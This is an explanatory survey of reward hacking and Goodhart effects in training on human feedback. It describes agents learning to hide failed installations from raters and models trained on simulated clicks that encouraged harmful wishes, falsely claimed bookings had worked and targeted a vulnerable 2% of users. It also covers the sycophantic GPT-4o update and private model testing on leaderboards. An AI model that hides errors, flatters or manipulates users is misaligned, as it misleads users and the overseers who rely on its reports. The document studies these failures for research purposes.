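The hidden failure is worse than the admitted one, but the rater scores it 2 points higher and, under the Bradley–Terry formula, would prefer it about 88% of the time. If the installation works half the time, trying it is worth 3.5 points on average when the agent shows any errors and 3 when it hides them. Under the rater's labels, hiding errors would average 4.5, so RLHF would teach the agent to hide them even if it had no intention to deceive.

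More suspicious raters would remove this incentive. If p is the probability they assign to a hidden failure, they value the short log at 1 − 6p, which falls below −4 once p exceeds 5/6. But such raters can also penalise an agent that is right to stop early. Suppose p is 0.9 and the installation works only one time in ten. The best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater can see what happened. Training on these labels therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because raters suspect that the short log hides a failure.

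Lang and colleagues prove that these two kinds of error are the only ones possible in their model. If the labels favour a behaviour that is not the best one, that behaviour must either make raters overestimate the results more, or make the actual results worse to stop raters underestimating them. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove these errors.

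A developer who knew what raters believed about the hidden events could, in principle, correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the correction produced the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. Real raters' beliefs are harder to specify, because they vary from person to person and nobody forms a view about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines a simpler version that models only how far the rater believes certain valuable features are present. Where a complete log exists, showing it to raters is more direct, but they need the time and skill to read it.

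### Time, sources and expertise

Clean tests of how extra time affects accuracy are hard to find. The closest evidence is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people recruited online checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. In the first round, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and people checked about 25 sentences an hour. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy was 82.7%, and the average pace across the experiments was about 13 sentences an hour. The raters had also had more practice by then, so we can't say how much of the gain came from slowing down.

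The evidence that access to sources helps raters is clearer. Between those two rounds, Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help from an AI fact-checker on sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. Unaided raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its conclusions, judged 73.3% correctly. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement.

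Showing raters the fact-checker's conclusions cancelled out the benefit of showing them its evidence. With the evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they got up to 86% right where the verdict was correct, but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. By the later round, the evidence made no measurable difference, and a display with the reasoning, verdict and confidence level made the practised raters less accurate than working alone.

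Expertise should help raters judge answers that take specialist knowledge to check, but a general qualification may not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet they missed many bugs that other contractors had planted in the code. They often wrote short reviews, and some did not know the software libraries involved. None of these experiments had specialists and generalists judge the same answers, so they provide no estimate of how much accuracy a specialist adds.

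### Critiques, advisers and debate

The OpenAI study mainly tested written critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. It caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more imaginary or trivial problems, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

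The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters scored "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised. A persuasive critique could also lead a contractor to see a fault that isn't there. OpenAI did not test whether training on the revised labels produced a better model, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

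In later studies, people have often accepted an AI's suggestions without getting better at noticing its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions. Workers who saw a language model's suggested labels were no faster than the others, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. A developer who used those labels to evaluate the same model would greatly overestimate its performance.

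A single adviser who argues for one answer can make people less accurate than they were without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or a debate between two AI systems. Among people who began with mainstream views, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. The adviser also tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right, whereas confidence matched accuracy more closely after debates.

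Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with claims about little-known science and technology. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, readers' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and 57.6% is not far above chance when there are two options. But readers who were very confident after a debate were right more often, so a developer could give their labels more weight. Combining several readers' judgements by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

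Debate does not always help raters. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing cases about each sentence, and these raters did no better than unaided ones. Each debate was a single exchange, and the raters may have ignored it.

### Judging specialised and long work in 2026

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad comparison, found that non-experts did worse overall than GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the best ones. The study gave more than 420 people recruited online specialised science questions, long texts, factual questions and conversations that might involve deception, and compared their majority answer with the model's. Excluding one set of factual questions that was very easy for the model, people were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. On graduate-level science, people scored 44% and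 the model 68%. On the same kind of long passages that Wen and colleagues used, people scored 61% and the model 81%. People did slightly better than the model on one of the three sets about deception.

The raters could still have been a useful check if their mistakes had been very different from the model's, but the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. It did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

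Splitting a question into smaller parts and asking people about the uncertain ones helped more on some tasks. It raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on the long passages but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

These participants had to answer the questions themselves, which can be harder than judging someone else's answer, and a specialist would presumably do better on the science. Neither point is much evidence about the work of AI agents that write whole software projects. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code in a single file and said that this did not represent the agents they expected in future. None of the experiments described here asked experts to judge hours of work by a current agent. A developer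 that selects such work by human approval could estimate how often its raters accept faulty work by planting errors in a sample and counting how many the raters miss.

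## Using feedback from a product's users

Users can sometimes tell whether an answer solved their problem, which paid raters often can't. For example, someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula to be fixed can paste in the new one, check whether the total is right, and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under the answer. Developers can train on these clicks together with labels from paid raters, or instead of them.

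Clicks cost the developer almost nothing and can arrive in huge numbers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would get 500,000 labels a week. The clicks are also about real requests, whereas Anthropic's early raters had to think of things to ask.

### What a click records

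Users decide when to respond, so clicks can over-represent people with strong reactions. For example, if delighted users click thumbs-up 4% of the time, dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time, and merely satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, the clicks will under-represent the merely satisfied users.

| | Plain answers | Enthusiastic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delighted users | 0 | 2,000 |
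| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 80 | 130 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 60 | 90 |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 57% | 59% |

The enthusiastic style scores better on clicks, even though it left 30% of users dissatisfied, compared with 20% for the plain style. Collecting clicks from more users would not correct the error, because it comes from which users respond.

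Users also tend to judge an answer as soon as they have read it. That works when they ask for a formula, but someone who asks how to confront a colleague will probably rate the advice before trying it. Since users have no rating instructions, a thumbs-up may mean the answer was correct, quick or kind.

People who rate answers to their own questions know what they meant to ask. But they may also hope for a particular answer, and some researchers conjecture that training on their ratings makes reward models more sycophantic.

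### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company published a short account within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the longer account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

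OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which carries information about a user from one chat to another. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal puts an honest answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.2, so testing them separately would reveal no problem, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

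Before the release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company launched the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users.

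The A/B test was a poor check on this particular change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

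OpenAI then promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some models to volunteers first, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on clicks, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

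The two accounts establish what OpenAI changed, what its tests found and why it launched the model, but not what caused the sycophancy. In the first, OpenAI stated flatly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more cautious in the second, describing the combined effect of the changes as an "early assessment" and saying that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To find the cause, the company could have retrained the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but neither account reports such an experiment.

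### Whether people rate flattery more highly

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users reward agreement. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the chatbots endorsed the person's actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the others challenged them.

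People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. So the answers that got better ratings probably also did more harm.

The difference in ratings is modest. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a random person from the agreeable group would rate the answers higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Strong selection could enlarge the difference.

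In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They too rated flattering replies higher, by about 9% in one experiment and 15% in the other. People apparently like validation even in a quarrel that isn't theirs, so these results do not show that users are more biased than paid raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference, perhaps because their raters did not have to imagine receiving the reply.

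The replies in these experiments either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them, so some of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. All the participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently.

Asking users to give flattering responses lower ratings would probably not solve the problem. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many participants did not seem to recognise the flattery.

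### Training on simulated users

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used a training method that needs only answers marked good or bad, because users rarely compare two answers to the same question.

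They built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a thumbs-up, and the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training:

| Setting | What earned better feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error, which the user could not see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
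| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant first experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, the trained model encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The background text described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this description.

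The model could get the most approval by treating the two groups differently, and it had enough information about each user to do so. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Anthropic's early raters were an exception, because they chatted with the model and could reveal something about their tastes.

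A developer could easily miss behaviour directed at a vulnerable 2% of users. Someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the behaviour either, because the trained model scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. They added ordinary safety data, including Anthropic's preference labels, to the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when this data made up 75% of the total, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and more often talked users out of them, for example by asking whether they really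 wanted to visit New York in that weather.

The experiment used simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harm, and they concede that the harmful-advice setting is unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on clicks can do if some users respond this way, but not how many real users would. The failure it describes is also less visible than that of the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's behaviour so broadly that OpenAI noticed within days.

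### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

The same problems arise when users' votes help a developer choose between whole models. On the site Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. LMArena reports that it has collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models since May 2023. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale where a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote between them.

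*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of their preferred one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. This amounts to best-of-n selection applied to models instead of answers, so part of the winner's lead will be luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Publishing only the higher score would have gained them 17 points without any improvement in the model.

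Arena correctly replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, but choosing the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result even when the difference is pure noise. Arena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the inflation shrinks. It estimated the remaining advantage at about 11 points after 50 tested versions and 3,000 votes, enough to raise the model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

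Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains in simulations, though their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on it.

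New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes. If one of 27 versions won because it was the most cheerful, it will keep winning. Arena says its site helps companies find their best models, but this is true only to the extent that voters prefer better answers.

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 illustrates the difference. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place, but Meta released a different one to the public. The released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which also warns that the gaps between models were often small.

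Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons and updated its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental.

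Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on data in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat another model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their scores hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

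The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Some may come from practice on familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. But as Arena pointed out, an AI judge decided the ArenaHard contests, so the result does not show that people would have voted the same way. MMLU also does not measure improvements in how clearly a model explains things.

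### Adjusting votes for style

Arena has tried to separate the style of an answer from its substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the length of the answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists to the formula behind the scores. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z))}$$

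The β terms are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is how strongly voters favour length. Dividing by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens matter more between short answers, so z is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

Suppose γ is 1, model A always writes answers twice as long as model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes. Then z is 0.33 and the total in the inner brackets must be 0.41, so the models' strengths differ by only about 0.07. If their answers were equally long, A would win about 52% of the votes.

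In Arena's data, length affected users' votes far more than formatting did. After Arena adjusted its rankings for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the features its ranking adjusts for. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64% of votes. Very negative answers had also beaten them, in 54% of votes, probably in part because some visitors asked the chatbot to make fun of them. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the new adjustment, which suggests that tone had helped it.

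Because these adjustments are regressions on existing votes, they may penalise models whose longer answers are more informative. They would also miss an answer that endorses a bad plan in a neutral tone. An adjusted ranking also does not help a developer that trains on the raw votes.

### Paying contractors to judge users' conversations

A developer can also use its users' real requests but have other people judge the answers. OpenAI does this in Project Lily, whose contractors check ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy, among other things, and try to stop it from presenting itself as human. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of contractors take part and sometimes read whole conversations.

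If a user asks whether a quarrel was their sister's fault, a contractor has no personal reason to want the answer to be yes. But the contractor hears only one side of the quarrel and will not find out whether the advice worked. Cox found that some contractors let AI do the work, so the judgement may not be the contractor's own.

This kind of review also somewhat reduces users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users know people are reading their chats. Users who find out may become less candid, which would make their requests less representative of what people want help with. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

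A developer with labels from both users and contractors could compare them on the same answers. If users approve of many answers that contractors mark as sycophantic, the users are probably rewarding flattery. If users reject answers that contractors like, the contractors may have missed that the advice was impractical or the formula didn't work.

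## Deciding how hard to select

A developer has to decide how many answers to discard, whether the scores come from contractors, users or a reward model. Keeping the top tenth is mild selection, and keeping the top thousandth is strong. Stricter selection always raises the average score of the remaining answers, but its effect on their real helpfulness depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

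How the developer uses the scores also matters. In one round of data selection, the developer keeps the highest-scoring answers from a fixed batch. In continued optimisation, such as RLHF, the model keeps changing, so it can write answers unlike any in the original batch.

### What random error costs

Suppose each answer has a true value T, and its score S is T plus an error E that has nothing to do with T. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average true value of answers with a score of s is then

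$$E[T \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

An answer that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average, because high scores tend to reflect rating errors in the answer's favour as well as real merit. Statisticians call correcting the score for this shrinkage.

The variance of S is 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives a mean score of 1.755 × 1.41, or 2.48. Halving that gives the mean true value. The same steps work for stricter cutoffs:

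| Share kept | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 |

Random error halves the apparent gain at every cutoff, but harder selection still helps, with diminishing returns. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.64, and going to the top 0.1% adds only another 0.50. Each step also leaves a tenth as many training examples, unless the developer generates ten times as many answers.

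A developer can estimate the shrinkage from repeated labels. If two raters make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals the fraction in the formula. For example, a correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the apparent gain is real. If the raters share a bias, the estimate includes that bias as part of the true value, so the real gain is smaller than estimated.

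Selection also makes the score less informative about the answers that remain. In this example, score and true value have a correlation of 0.71 across all answers but only 0.30 within the top 1%. A developer who examined only the kept answers might conclude that the scores were nearly useless, even though selecting on them had raised the average true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the "benign" form of the law, because the correlation falls while true value keeps rising. They prove that it also occurs when the errors are correlated with true value, as long as the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than the errors do.

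### How selection enlarges a shared bias

Now suppose that 20% of answers have some feature, such as a confident tone, that has no connection with true value. Raters like it, and it adds 0.5 standard deviations to an answer's score. Let Q(t) be the share of a normal distribution that lies more than t standard deviations above its mean. Answers without the feature pass a cutoff of t with probability Q(t). Answers with it need only t − 0.5 from their other qualities, so they pass with probability Q(t − 0.5). The share of all answers that pass is

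$$0.8\,Q(t) + 0.2\,Q(t - 0.5)$$

To keep one answer in sixteen, the developer needs this to equal 0.0625, which happens when t is about 1.67. At that value, 12.2% of the answers with the feature pass, compared with 4.8% of those without it. The answers with the feature contribute 0.2 × 0.122, or about 0.0243, so they make up 39% of the answers kept.

Keeping one answer in a hundred requires a cutoff of about 2.48. Only 0.66% of answers without the feature pass, compared with 2.4% of those with it, and the feature appears in 48% of the kept answers. If only one in a million were kept, it would appear in about 75% of them. The feature adds the same bonus in both cases, but the bonus matters more at a high cutoff because so few answers pass without it.

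The bias would barely lower average quality. If the errors are otherwise as in the first example, the top 1% has a mean true value of 1.83 with the bias and 1.88 without it. A developer who measured only overall quality would think the selection had worked, even though the feature had become more than twice as common. That may be harmless if the feature is frequent use of headings, but it is more serious if the feature is agreement with whatever the user believes.

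Extra raters can make the bias slightly worse. If two raters score each answer, averaging halves the variance of their independent errors but does not change the bonus. The bonus is then larger relative to the spread of scores, and the feature appears in just over half of the top 1% of answers.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper for the conference ICML, give an exact formula for how much best-of-n selection changes any behaviour. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the answer's score quantile, meaning the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability U to the power n − 1. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability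 by n times that amount. The share of answers that show the behaviour therefore changes by

$$n \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(g,\, U^{\,n-1})$$

The covariance is positive if the behaviour is more common among high-scoring answers than among the rest. As n grows, the power gives more weight to answers near the top.

In the previous example, 20% of answers have a confident tone. With n = 2, the formula depends only on the average quantiles, which are 0.61 for confident answers and 0.47 for the others. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is the difference between these averages (here 0.138 before rounding) multiplied by the share of answers with the behaviour and the share without it. This is 0.138 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.022. Doubling it gives a rise of 4.4 percentage points, from 20% to 24.4%. With n = 16, the share rises to about 37%, close to the 39% found in the top sixteenth. If a model almost never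 shows a behaviour, the product of the two shares is close to zero, so there is little for selection to increase.

The formula describes one round of selection. For continued optimisation, Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF and derive a condition they call the reward gap, which compares the average scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. If the answers that agree score higher, light optimisation makes the model agree with false beliefs more often.

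Under heavier optimisation, the highest scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and 95% of these score 0, while 5% are explained so well that they score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15, and best-of-2 selection raises its share from 50% to about 73%. But 100 answers usually include at least one excellent correction, so best-of-100 selection cuts agreement to about 8%. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to show that the direction of the change can reverse as selection gets heavier. It can also reverse from less agreement to more, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

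The reward gap comes from the labels. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A majority for agreement therefore does not guarantee a gap in its favour. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting answers a slightly higher reward on average.

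A developer can't remove this bias by balancing the topics. If raters like answers that side with the user, they will reward answers that match each user's politics, whether left-wing or right-wing. The labels could look balanced on every political question, and a model trained on them could still learn to agree with the user.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is, using factual questions where the user had either added a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The researchers then scored all the answers with three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

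These reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but they scored the supportive response higher often enough to matter. Style may partly explain this, because the instruction to support the user probably also produced a warmer, more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. The reward models are also small, and developers often use larger, unpublished ones, so the current rate at the leading companies is unknown.

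The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selection. They separated the prompts on which a reward model scored agreement above correction from those on which it scored correction higher, then ran best-of-n selection on answers from a different language model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. This result is somewhat expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, so a developer can look for the problem before selecting any data.

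Shapira and colleagues also propose that developers subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making the model agree with such beliefs more than it did before. For example, if every agreeing answer scored 0.4 higher than every correcting one, the penalty would be 0.4. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this penalty changes the result of RLHF the least.

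They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The penalty requires a detector that can identify when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the user. The detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it could learn to endorse a false belief in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out facts that contradict the belief.

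They also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat, for example, will write a prompt that assumes it and prefer the answer that agrees. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, it applies to clicks from a product's users and to raters who wrote their own prompts, as Anthropic's early raters did. Nobody has tested it, but a developer could do so by having each prompt's author and an independent rater label the same pairs of answers.

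### When harder selection makes answers worse

In all the examples with normal errors, stricter selection still improved the answers. That can change if a few errors are very large. Suppose a scoring system is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, but gives the remaining one 10 extra points whatever its quality. True values again have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Share kept | Mean true value |
|---|---|
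| 10% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 0 |

The rare mistakes hardly matter when the developer keeps a large share of the answers. But they make up half of the top 0.2% and all of the top 0.1%, where selecting by score is no better than picking answers at random. Yet these scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true value, compared with 0.71 in the first example, where harder selection kept helping. A high correlation across ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that it is safe to select strongly on a score.

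A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected answers rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average for unselected answers.

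The paper derives a rough minimum for the share of answers to keep. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, the minimum is √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, a developer should keep at least about half of the answers, and with 0.99 at least 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits depend on whether an extreme score is more likely to come from an exceptionally good answer or from an exceptionally large error. In another of the paper's examples, true values also have a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the errors, and the decline begins only when the developer keeps about one answer in four million. If true values have the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide however strictly the developer selects.

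*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for one round of selection. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average true value back to its level before selection. If the errors have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

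They also examine continued optimisation. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when two models give similar probabilities to the same answers. Developers hope that the penalty keeps the model close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. But if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model could behave normally almost always and very rarely give an answer with an enormous, undeserved score. Its average score would be very high and its divergence close to zero, but its answers would be no better than before. The proof shows that such models exist but does not show that training would find them.

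Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

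Human ratings on a fixed scale can't have heavy-tailed errors, because a rating from 1 to 7 can be at most six points too high. A reward model's score has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the score would prevent the failure these errors cause, but a cap also removes real differences between the best answers.

### When the errors depend on the answer

Light tails are not enough if the size of the errors depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose raters score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large errors on ordinary ones. These errors are normally distributed and average zero, so the raters are not biased towards any answer. Only ordinary answers can then be overrated, and at a high enough cutoff they will make up nearly all the answers kept. Kwa and colleagues use a version of this example to show why their favourable result requires errors to be independent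 of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

Hard selection does even more harm if the largest errors favour the worst answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when true value is lowest. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the selected answers falls towards the minimum, rather than returning to the average of all answers. They call this the "strong" form of Goodhart's law. Surprisingly, the fall in their example is faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone does not determine how much damage selection does.

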